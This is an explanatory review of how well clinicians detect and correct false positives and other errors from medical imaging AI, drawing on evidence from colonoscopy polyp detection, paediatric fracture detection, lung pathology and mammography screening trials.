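# Can clinicians catch the errors of medical imaging AI? Expert review of false positives in segmentation and diagnosis

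## What the software produces and what the reviewer must do

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to a particular organ, tumour or other structure. Radiologists use the result to count tumours and measure whether they are growing. Radiotherapy teams use it to plan where radiation should go and which organs it should spare. They call the outline of a structure a contour. For a long time people drew these outlines by hand, slice by slice. Software can now draw them in under a minute, but it sometimes makes mistakes, and hospitals rely on clinicians to catch them. Researchers disagree about how well this safeguard works, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing exactly what the software shows the clinician.

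### From scan to mask

A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of cells called voxels. Most current segmentation software is a neural network trained on scans in which people had already assigned the voxels to structures. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the network learns patterns from those scans and uses them to predict a label for each voxel of a new one. It first produces a score for each voxel, usually between 0 and 1. The score is not necessarily a probability, so a score of 0.7 may be right more or less than 70% of the time.

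The remaining steps are simple. Jaume, Wang and Warfield (2026), in *Scale-Aware 3D Deep Learning for Robust Brain Metastasis Detection in Multimodal MRI*, describe a typical version for brain metastases, which are tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body. They choose a threshold, for example 0.6, and only voxels that score above it go into the mask. A second program then joins touching voxels into lumps, treats each lump as one predicted tumour, and discards lumps smaller than 0.01 ml. The clinician sees the remaining lumps. In a plain mask, a lump that only just cleared the threshold looks the same as one that scored 0.99.

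Lowering the threshold lets fainter voxels into the mask. Some belong to small or dim tumours that the software would otherwise have missed, and others to blood vessels, scars or noise, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Tushar and Lo (2026), in *Tri-Reader*, measured this trade-off for software that proposes lung nodules (small spots in the lung, most of them harmless) for people to check. On one set of screening scans, lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.05 reduced missed nodules from 48 to 29 but increased candidates from 2,335 to 4,168. They chose 0.20. Removing the size filter has a similar effect. When Jaume and colleagues switched it off, their software found 17% of the very smallest tumours instead of 6%, and false marks rose from 2.6 to 6.3 per patient.

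Lowering the threshold does not always recover missed lesions. *Mammographic Lesion Segmentation with Lightweight Models* (2026) reports a test on mammograms from an outside source in which the share of the lesions that the model recovered hardly changed as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.9. If the model gives a tumour a score near zero, it will miss that tumour at any sensible threshold.

### Kinds of error, and how to count them

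A false positive is an area the software wrongly marks as disease or as part of a structure. For example, PET scans show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar. Tumours take up a lot of it, but so do the healthy brain, heart and kidneys, so software can mistake these organs for tumours. *A whole-body FDG-PET/CT Dataset with manually annotated Tumor Lesions* (Gatidis, Hepp and colleagues, 2022) shows a model marking part of a normal left kidney as tumour. A false negative is disease, or part of a structure, that the software fails to mark, such as a small metastasis left entirely unmarked. A boundary error is a mark on the right structure with its edge in the wrong place, such as a tumour outline that extends 3 mm into healthy lung.

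*Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* reports on software that found 502 of 607 brain metastases, missed 105, and made 41 definite false marks.

- Sensitivity is the share of real findings that the software marks: 502 / 607, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value, which engineers call precision, is the share of marks that are real: 502 / (502 + 41), or 92%.

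That second figure depends on which marks count as false. The researchers first recorded 82 false marks, then decided that 41 of them deserved another look from a neuroradiologist. If all 82 count as false, the predictive value drops to 86%. People also usually produce the reference standard, the diagnosis or outline against which the software is scored. The Royal College of Radiologists calls manual contours a surrogate for the truth, and that caution applies to every number in this field.

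Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears. If the software leaves 90 of 100 healthy scans unmarked, its specificity is 90%. This measure works well for whole patients but badly for individual tumours, because nobody can count the places in a brain where a tumour is absent. Segmentation papers therefore tend to report false marks per patient. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based methods for automatic detection and segmentation*, the most sensitive model found about 80% of brain metastases and made roughly 2.5 false marks per patient, though the number varied widely between patients. A reviewer using such software will regularly have false marks to reject.

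For outlines, the usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). If P is the set of voxels the software marked and G the set in the reference outline, then

Dice = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

If two outlines each enclose 100 voxels and share 80 of them, their Dice score is 160 / 200, or 0.8. Surface Dice instead measures the fraction of points on both surfaces that lie within a chosen tolerance of the other surface. If each outline has 500 surface points, and 400 on each lie within 2 mm of the other outline, surface Dice is 800 / 1,000, or 0.8.

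Dice is a poor guide to what a reviewer has to fix. If the software marks all of a 1,000-voxel tumour plus 200 voxels too many, Dice is 0.91 whether the extra voxels form a thin rim around the tumour or a separate blob in a healthy kidney. The rim may not matter, but the blob falsely indicates a second cancer. For this reason, Gatidis and colleagues counted disconnected false regions and wholly missed tumours separately from Dice.

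Dice can also hide missed tumours. If a patient has one tumour of 1,000 voxels and two of 10 voxels each, and the software marks only the large one, perfectly, Dice is 0.99 even though the software has missed two of the three tumours. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) catalogues similar problems, including pairs of outlines with quite different edges and identical Dice. Surface Dice does somewhat better on edges. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 13 measures on 49 pelvic cases, in which surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm best matched what clinicians would accept.

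### How the marks reach the clinician

How easily a clinician can overrule a mask can depend on when they see it. In second-reader use, the clinician reads the scan unaided and forms an opinion before turning on the software's marks. In concurrent use, the marks are available throughout the reading. The US FDA distinguishes these two designs in its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) and warns that a reader's performance may depend on the timing, shape and number of the marks. Results from one arrangement therefore may not hold for another.

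In first-reader use, the software examines the scan first and the clinician reviews only the candidates it marks. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes all three designs and notes that many approved products work as second readers. First-reader use promises to save the most time because the clinician no longer searches the whole scan, but a clinician may never see a tumour that the software leaves unmarked. Some breast screening studies let the software clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading, so no clinician can override its decision. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the share of scans removed in this way ranged from 20% to 70%.

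Radiotherapy uses an edit-and-approve process, in which software draws contours of the organs and sometimes the treatment area, and a clinician corrects them and signs them off. Britain's health technology assessor, NICE, cleared nine such products in 2023 on condition that a health professional reviews every contour before use. The Royal College of Radiologists holds whoever approves a contour responsible for it. It asks reviewers to check each structure on every slice and in three planes, starting with the treatment target and the organs close to it, and to edit only where the change would affect the treatment plan. This slightly complicates the evidence, because clinicians may have seen an error and reasonably left it uncorrected.

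### What the reviewer knows that the mask does not contain

A mask is a list of voxels. The person checking it can draw on a good deal more.

A reviewer's most obvious resource is knowledge of normal anatomy. A radiologist recognises a kidney and knows that it lights up on PET. Engineers have improved the software by adding some of this knowledge. *Effect of Anatomic Contextual Information on the Performance* compares two versions of a brain metastasis model, one trained on tumours alone and the other on tumours plus labels for normal structures. The added labels raised median positive predictive value from 0.50 to 0.77. Tushar and Lo use a cruder method, discarding any lung nodule candidate that lies outside the lungs. Such improvements also remove the false positives that a clinician would have found easiest to reject.

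Reviewers can also judge a finding by how the disease usually behaves. Lung cancer often spreads to the adrenal glands, bones and brain, so a new spot there deserves more suspicion than one where the disease rarely spreads. The patient's history also helps, since a bright area beside a recent surgical wound is quite likely to be healing tissue. Earlier scans may show that a supposed tumour has not changed for six years. Baroudi and colleagues point out that clinicians are used to having the physical examination, endoscopy and other images available, but often do not get them in studies of contour quality. Such studies may understate how well the same clinicians could do at work, although busy clinicians do not always open the old scans.

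### Two ways to be led astray

Clinicians who know enough to spot an error may still defer to a confident-looking mark. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Psychologists first described it in aviation. The standard definition, from Mosier and colleagues (quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*), divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the software marks a normal kidney as tumour and the radiologist reports a tumour. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the software raised no alarm, as when a radiologist misses a liver metastasis that the software left unmarked.

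Omission errors are more serious than they sound. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs using software that warns of dangerous orders. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no software. The study did not test whether clinicians reading scans catch false marks more often than missing ones.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or outline on the final judgement, even when the reviewer edits it. For example, the software might draw the edge of a tumour 6 mm too far out. A reviewer who notices the error might move the edge in by 4 mm and stop because it now looks reasonable, leaving it 2 mm too far out. Auto-contours may encourage anchoring because, as the Royal College of Radiologists observes, they tend to have smooth edges and a plausible shape. Researchers can test for such biases with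 planted errors, which they insert on purpose to see how reviewers respond.

### Why one number is not enough

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the software produced. The correction rate, r, is the share of the software's wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. It is nearly useless on its own, because a reviewer who deletes every mark on every scan has a correction rate of 100%. We therefore also need the wrongful dismissal rate, d, which is the share of correct marks that the reviewer rejects.

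Suppose the software makes T true marks and F false ones, and the reviewer either keeps or deletes each. The reviewer keeps T(1 − d) of the true marks and lets through F(1 − r) of the false ones. The positive predictive value after review is therefore

T(1 − d) / [T(1 − d) + F(1 − r)].

In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 marks, of which 700 are true and 300 are false. The reviewer removes 80% of the false marks (r) and 5% of the true ones (d). That leaves 665 true marks and 60 false ones, so predictive value rises from 70% to about 92%, but the reviewer has also thrown out 35 real findings.

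If r equals d, the formula gives T / (T + F), the value before review, so the reviewer has done no better than someone deleting marks at random. Review improves predictive value only to the extent that r exceeds d.

Whether the same reviewer helps or does harm also depends on the software. If r stays at 80% and d at 5%, but the software improves to 960 true marks and 40 false, the reviewer removes 32 false marks and 48 true ones. Predictive value still rises from 96% to 99%, even though the reviewer removes more real findings than false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each mistake is. In the original example, the reviewer removes 240 false marks and 35 true ones, so review is worthwhile as long as losing a real finding is less than about seven times as bad as keeping a false one. Losing a real finding could easily be worse than that if it is a treatable cancer.

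The formula treats every mark as something to keep or delete, so it doesn't cover boundary errors that the reviewer only partly corrects. It also leaves out lesions that the software never marked. Suppose the patients in the example had 900 real lesions, of which the software marked 700. Review would lower sensitivity from 78% (700 / 900) to 74% (665 / 900). Even with a perfect r and d, a reviewer who only checks marks can't raise sensitivity above 78%. To find any of the other 200 lesions, someone has to search the scan.

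## The case for relying on expert review

Optimists expect a trained clinician to reject most false positives quickly and at little risk, partly because they think people and software make mistakes for different reasons. Lung software may mark a blood vessel as a nodule because a vessel seen end-on looks like a small round spot on a single slice. A radiologist can scroll through the neighbouring slices and see that the spot is part of a tube. The false nodule reaches the report only if the radiologist also mistakes the vessel for a nodule.

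The chance of that happening is

P(software wrong) × P(reader wrong, given that the software is wrong).

If the two kinds of error are independent, the second term is the reader's usual error rate. For example, if the software wrongly marks 10% of harmless spots and the reader misjudges 10% of those, only 1% of harmless spots are reported as disease. If the software and the reader tend to misjudge the same spots, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the review would have removed none of the software's false positives.

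The case for expert review also assumes that false marks are quick to check. A mark shows the reader where to look, whereas finding a tumour that the software missed means searching the whole scan. This gives developers a reason to make the software sensitive and let the reader reject the extra marks. When Tushar and Lo lowered the cut-off on their lung software, it produced roughly 95 more false marks for each extra nodule it found. If a radiologist can dismiss each mark in two seconds, finding an extra nodule takes about three more minutes. That time would be well spent if the nodule were an early cancer, though most are not.

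Finally, the clinician has information that the software lacks, such as the patient's history, and can often find out more. These arguments hold especially well in colonoscopy, where the evidence for relying on expert review is strongest.

### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. This is detection rather than segmentation, but the endoscopist still has to judge whether each box contains a polyp.

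Manufacturers have good reason to make these systems sensitive, even if that means more false alarms. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh (2023) work for the company that makes GI Genius, the first such product on the market. In *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods*, they argue that the box marking a suspected polyp matters most when the polyp has just come into view and the endoscopist has not yet noticed it. The second version of GI Genius flagged 86.5% of test polyps at least as early as the average of five expert endoscopists. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more polyps. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites a system whose developers raised the confidence level from 10% to 30%, which cut false alarms from 7.8% of video frames to 2.7% but lowered sensitivity from 94% to 88%.

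The standard figures on how endoscopists cope with false alarms come from Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*. Two expert endoscopists reviewed 40 video recordings from a randomised trial of GI Genius and examined every false alarm that occurred while the camera was being withdrawn. There were 27.3 per examination on average, or more than two a minute. Folds and other features of the bowel wall caused 88% of them, and bowel contents caused the rest.

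Endoscopists dismissed nearly all of these false positives at once. Only 1.6 per examination, or 5.7%, led to extra inspection, which took an average of 4.8 seconds each time. This added about eight seconds per patient, which the researchers reported as 0.7% of withdrawal time in their results and 1% in their conclusion. Several of the researchers had consulted for Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, and all had used equipment on loan from the company.

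Later studies found similar numbers. *Comparing the number and relevance of false activations* (Anderloni, 2022) applied the same classification to two systems and found comparable results. On one of them, 1.8 alarms per examination needed a further look. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* (Spataru, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 trial in Italy and Taiwan that again found 27.3 false alarms per examination, with no significant change in withdrawal time.

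*Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, a randomised trial of 1,254 adults at six Chinese hospitals. The system also timed the withdrawal and prompted endoscopists to slow down or clean the bowel. The 15 endoscopists had low or middling detection rates before the trial. They had to check every box carefully, even one that appeared for a single frame.

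Across 623 recordings, the system raised 809 false alarms, or 1.3 per examination. Endoscopists spent no time on 515 of them, up to a second on 255, between one and three seconds on 36, and longer on only 3. None led to a biopsy or the removal of a polyp. Meanwhile, the share of patients in whom endoscopists found at least one adenoma rose from 22.6% to 32.7%. Some of that gain probably came from the prompts about speed and cleaning, and some may have come from endoscopists trying harder because they knew researchers were recording them.

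The wider evidence also shows a benefit. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials where patients had two consecutive examinations, the software reduced the share of adenomas missed by the first examination from 35.3% to 16.1%. The gain may be smaller for endoscopists who already find many adenomas. In a trial of 1,356 people at hospitals with high detection rates, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant increase in detection only in an exploratory subgroup, and tiny adenomas accounted for it. Still, the benefit of finding more adenomas seems to outweigh an occasional second or two of distraction.

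### What counts as a false alarm

The difference between 27 false alarms per examination and 1.3 may partly reflect how researchers count, as well as differences between the systems. Hsieh and colleagues found averages ranging from 0.07 to 27.3 per examination across studies. Some researchers count every box that appears, however briefly, while others count only boxes that last more than one or two seconds or that follow the same spot continuously. More than 90% of false alarms last less than half a second, so this choice can change the total greatly.

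The definition of a false positive poses a more serious problem. Hsieh and colleagues generally describe it as a polyp prompt for something the endoscopist does not consider a polyp, and Cherubini and Ngo Dinh define it in much the same way. By that definition, endoscopists reject 100% of false positives, because an alarm counts as a false positive only if they reject it. Hassan and colleagues' figures are therefore useful as a measure of how quickly endoscopists reject the boxes they reject, but they don't provide a correction rate.

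In an invented example, the software draws 30 boxes. The endoscopist ignores 27 folds, removes two harmless bumps, and ignores one flat adenoma after mistaking it for another fold. The endoscopist has therefore rejected 27 of the 29 boxes around things that did not need removing (93%) and wrongly dismissed the only box around an adenoma. The usual count would instead treat all 28 ignored boxes as false alarms, rejected with no time lost.

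It is hard to say how often endoscopists dismiss a correct box. Having experts re-examine the recording, as Hassan and colleagues did, should catch some of these mistakes, but the experts can judge only what the camera showed. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, warn that sceptical endoscopists may dismiss boxes without a close look. Their paper shows a box around a faint, slightly raised patch in the distance, which turned out on closer inspection to be an adenoma. Hsieh and colleagues add that the polyps endoscopists miss tend to be on screen for less time than the ones they find. A very brief alarm may therefore sometimes mark a real polyp.

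The definition can also include findings that a doctor would want to know about. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps*, the 52 false positives include four ulcers, four tumours beneath the bowel lining and a cyst. None of these is a polyp, but it would be odd to count ignoring them as a success.

### Alarms that endoscopists believed

An endoscopist who wrongly believes an alarm usually removes harmless tissue, in which a pathologist then finds no adenoma. Trials record these removals, so they can be used to measure such mistakes without relying on the circular definition. In Liu and colleagues' trial, none of the 809 false alarms led to a biopsy, yet pathologists examined about one harmless lesion for every two patients in the same group. The software may have drawn boxes around many of those lesions, but it barely raised the number removed, which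 was 0.53 per examination with the software and 0.49 without. The share of patients who had only harmless tissue removed was 11.8% with the software and 13.7% without, which is no real difference.

Other trials are less reassuring. In four of the six early randomised trials that Hsieh and colleagues reviewed, endoscopists took significantly more samples of harmless polyps when they used the software, typically about twice as many. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 21 trials, also led by Cesare Hassan, endoscopists removed 0.52 harmless polyps per examination with the software and 0.34 without, or about one extra removal for every five or six patients (The Hospitalist). The researchers warned that the software may increase overdiagnosis and overtreatment (Healio, 2023).

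Not all of these removals are mistakes. The software correctly identified the harmless polyps as polyps. Hsieh and colleagues point out that some hyperplastic polyps, which these trials counted as harmless, can lead to cancer by a different route and are worth removing. Nobody knows how many of the extra removals were unnecessary. But the increase shows that a box can lead an endoscopist to remove a polyp, which the tiny delays in Hassan and colleagues' recordings would not suggest.

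*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether developers can rely on clinicians to reject false positives. The same group of endoscopists examined 3,047 people using one of two systems or no software. Both systems had found every polyp in earlier testing, but their false alarm rates differed.

| | No software | More false alarms (3.2%) | Fewer false alarms (0.6%) |
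|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Rate of removing harmless tissue | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

The noisier system led to more unnecessary removals than the other without helping endoscopists find more adenomas. If endoscopists could easily filter out false alarms, the two systems should have done about equally well. Experience did not prevent the extra removals. Among endoscopists with high detection rates, the rate of removing harmless tissue rose from 22.6% without software to 30.1% with the noisier system, while it hardly changed among those with lower detection rates.

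Chung and colleagues suspect alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings that are usually wrong. Their study can't establish this, because the two systems may have differed in other ways and the average number of harmless lesions per examination was similar in all three groups. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Young, Edwards and Singh, 2023) cites a survey that would fit with alarm fatigue, in which more than 80% of gastroenterologists using one system were concerned about excessive false alarms. Eight seconds of extra inspection may be the wrong way to measure the effect of 27 interruptions.

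Colonoscopy therefore supports a modest version of the optimistic view. Endoscopists ignore most spurious boxes, and they find more adenomas with the software than without it. But they still act on some false alarms, and making the software more sensitive can backfire. The results are also mostly short-term, so they don't show whether endoscopists lose skill after months of relying on the software.

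### Fractures in children with brittle bones

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) more directly addresses who is right when experts and software disagree. It tested a commercial fracture detector on 336 X-rays from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. These children's X-rays are difficult to read because they often show old, healing and new fractures in bones that already look unusual. The developers had not trained the detector specifically for the condition. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read the X-rays first without the tool and then, at least eight weeks later, with its marks.

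At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the tool in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 (88%). In most of those 76, the tool had missed a fracture. When the tool marked a fracture and most of the radiologists had seen none, the radiologists were right 24 times out of 27. This is good evidence that specialists have knowledge that the software lacks.

The 86 disagreements are much weaker evidence that the radiologists would overrule the tool. They come from the first round, before the radiologists had seen the tool's marks, so nobody had the chance to defer to it. They also reflect a majority of five out of seven radiologists, whereas in a hospital a single radiologist usually has to decide.

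The count also leaves out errors that the radiologists shared with the tool. If the tool marked a false fracture and three of the seven radiologists made the same mistake, only four contradicted it, so the case is not among the 86. Counted fracture by fracture, the tool's errors were 62 false marks and 80 missed fractures, or 142 in total. The 76 are about half of these. That proportion is rough, because the researchers did not require false marks to be in the same place, but it is too low to support the claim that experts catch 88% of the tool's errors.

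On its own, the tool wrongly reported a fracture on 31 images. In the second round, the average radiologist using the tool did so on 13.6. Even if all of those mistakes came from believing the tool, the radiologist must have rejected at least 17 of its 31 false reports, a correction rate of at least 56%. The tool correctly reported a fracture on 119 images, and the average radiologist missed a fracture on 14.6 images in total, so the wrongful dismissal rate was at most 12%. These limits are loose, but they show that the radiologists did far better than they would have by rejecting reports at random.

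In one image, the radiologists were not misled by the tool's false positive. The tool wrongly marked a fracture at a growth plate near the top of a 12-year-old's thigh bone. Growth plates are normal gaps in a child's bone that can look like breaks. None of the radiologists had reported a fracture there, and none changed their mind after seeing the mark.

In the second round, however, the average radiologist also withdrew about 16 correctly identified fractures that the tool had failed to mark. Counting by fracture, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 79.9% to 77.1%, while their specificity rose from 73.1% to 83.0%. Their overall accuracy improved, but largely because the tool led them to withdraw their own false positives. No group reread the images without the tool, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

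### Do experts and software make different mistakes?

If experts and software make errors independently, an expert should be about as likely to be right when the software is wrong as on any other case. A lung pathology trial can be used to check this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PulmoFoundation, a model that suggests diagnoses from microscope slides of lung tissue. In the trial, eight pathologists each read 658 cases with and without the model's suggestions, in random order and four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings.

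With the model's help, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. In 477 pairs the pathologist was wrong alone and right with the model, while the reverse happened in only 32. This is a good reason to consider giving pathologists the model, but the gains mostly reflect the model correcting the pathologists, because the model was rarely wrong.

The model gave a wrong suggestion in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those (22%) and gave the same wrong answer as the model in 93. Automation bias does not account for all 93, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong when reading without the model. In the other 12, a pathologist who was right alone went along with the model's mistake.

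Pathologists working alone tended to misread the same slides as the model. They were wrong about 17% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent of the model's, they should have been wrong in about 20 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong. They were wrong in at least 81. If all eight pathologists saw the same suggestions, the 120 readings cover only 15 cases, so the exact figure could easily differ in another sample, but the gap is very large.

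The trial also shows how review can reduce accuracy. Accepting every suggestion from the model would have given the correct diagnosis in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who reviewed the suggestions were right in only 91.7%. They corrected 26 suggestions, or 22% of the wrong ones, but must have rejected roughly 350, or about 7% of the correct ones. The wrongful rejections outnumbered the corrections because so few of the model's suggestions were wrong.

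That rule would not be safe in general. In a separate test on consecutive patients, the same model wrongly predicted lymph node spread in 95 of the 300 patients whose cancer had not spread there. Expert review could be very valuable for this task, but the trial with the eight pathologists did not include it.

Software and experts can also share weaknesses in colonoscopy. Lei and colleagues tested a detection system and seven endoscopists, who had each performed more than 5,000 examinations, on the same 464 still images. The system correctly left 86.6% of polyp-free images unmarked, compared with 85.4% for the endoscopists. Folds in the bowel wall were the main cause of false positives for both.

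Endoscopists dismiss false boxes easily, probably because they don't have to judge from a still image. They can move the camera closer, inflate the bowel or wash the spot, and soon see that a suspicious area is just a fold. Because a better view is a few seconds away, they can dismiss a false box even if they and the software would misread the same still image. A pathologist looking at a slide can't get a better view so easily, and checking a suggested diagnosis can mean making the whole diagnosis again. Someone reviewing a tumour outline on a finished scan has more options than the pathologist but fewer than the endoscopist. They can scroll through the slices, compare other images and open earlier scans, and reader studies of stroke MRI and lymphoma scans have looked at how well reviewers do in that position. But they can't move the camera, and if the scan itself is ambiguous they may have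 to order another one.

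## The case that expert review is a weak safeguard

Sceptics doubt that a clinician who has already seen the software's answer can give a real second opinion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, acknowledges that recent studies call into question the hope that people and software will catch each other's errors.

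The optimists' calculation depends on how often clinicians are wrong when the software is wrong. Seeing the software's suggestion can raise that rate, so clinicians' error rate when they read scans alone may underestimate it. Suppose a radiologist working alone would mistake a certain harmless shadow for a tumour 10% of the time, but would do so 40% of the time when the software has marked it. Review would then let through four times as many of these false positives as the hospital would expect from the radiologist's unaided record.

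A mark can have this effect by changing where the reader looks or what seems plausible. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's assessment. The residents used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first impression, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. Those residents may have become more confident without learning anything new from the image.

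Both effects can occur even in knowledgeable clinicians. A radiologist may know that overlapping ribs can look like a nodule, but not think of it when the software has already marked the area as a nodule. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, point out that timing also matters. Doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after they have looked at the scan themselves. If they see the software's diagnosis first, they may search for features that fit it and neglect the rest of the image.

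### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American radiologists' adoption of computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in the 2000s was a large, unplanned test of expert review. This older software marks possible cancers, and the radiologist decides which marks need further tests. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

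CAD was supposed to catch subtle cancers that radiologists overlook. Early support came from laboratory studies of how often the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic claim, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. Among 1,000 women, CAD would then help find about one extra cancer, and radiologists would have to act on that one useful mark while dismissing between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones.

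Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states began using computer-aided detection (CAD). Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Radiologists recalled women for more tests after 13.2% of mammograms, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

That is 31 extra recalls per 1,000 mammograms, almost all of them false alarms. If CAD put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those mammograms, radiologists could have caused the whole increase by accepting 0.8% to 1.6% of them. They may have dismissed more than 98% of the false marks and still recalled nearly a third more women. The calculation is rough because it combines figures from different sources, but it shows that a high correction rate is a weak safeguard when the software makes thousands of mistakes.

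The before-and-after figures may partly reflect other changes that happened at the same time, because facilities chose for themselves whether to adopt CAD. Unfamiliarity with the software is an unlikely explanation, because the results were similar when the analysis left out each facility's first three months of use. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to show whether radiologists were missing more or fewer tumours.

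Lehman and colleagues had far more data, all of it from digital mammography. Radiologists in their study read 495,818 examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it between 2003 and 2009. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

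Radiologists who used CAD saw many false marks but recalled no more healthy women than those who worked without it, which supports the view that experts can catch false positives. But CAD also failed to help them find more cancers, which was the reason for buying it. In response to these results, the physician Joshua Fenton urged Congress in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* to stop Medicare from paying for it.

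CAD may have led some radiologists to miss cancers. Lehman and colleagues separately analyzed the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and found that their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They advise caution about this subgroup result, and the unaided readings were a small share of the total. But the result is consistent with an earlier reader study they cite, in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if CAD had not marked them.

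Using CAD may harm the best readers' performance most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises earlier research on CAD, including one experiment in which incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided. It also cites Povyakalo and colleagues, who found that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers least able to tell cancer from harmless tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six readers who were best at it. Six is a small group, but those readers evidently stopped using some of their knowledge when the software was on.

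### Screening trials of current AI

Newer software has done much better. Sweden's MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

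Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening round has failed to find them and before the next one. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*

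| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, with 44% less reading for radiologists in the AI group. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so nobody yet knows whether the extra detection saves lives.

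These results are a serious problem for a strong version of the sceptical view. If radiologists routinely believed false marks, the AI group should have had more false recalls, and it did not. Non-randomised studies point the same way. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two in which screening with AI support detected 17% and 18% more cancers. The study with the 17% increase also had 32% fewer false positives.

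But MASAI tested a whole system, including the use of software to select which mammograms got two readers. To calculate how often radiologists corrected the software's false marks, one would also need to know how many they saw and how many of those led to a recall. The overall result could be good even if radiologists often followed the software's mistakes, as long as those mistakes were rare and did less harm than the correct marks did good.

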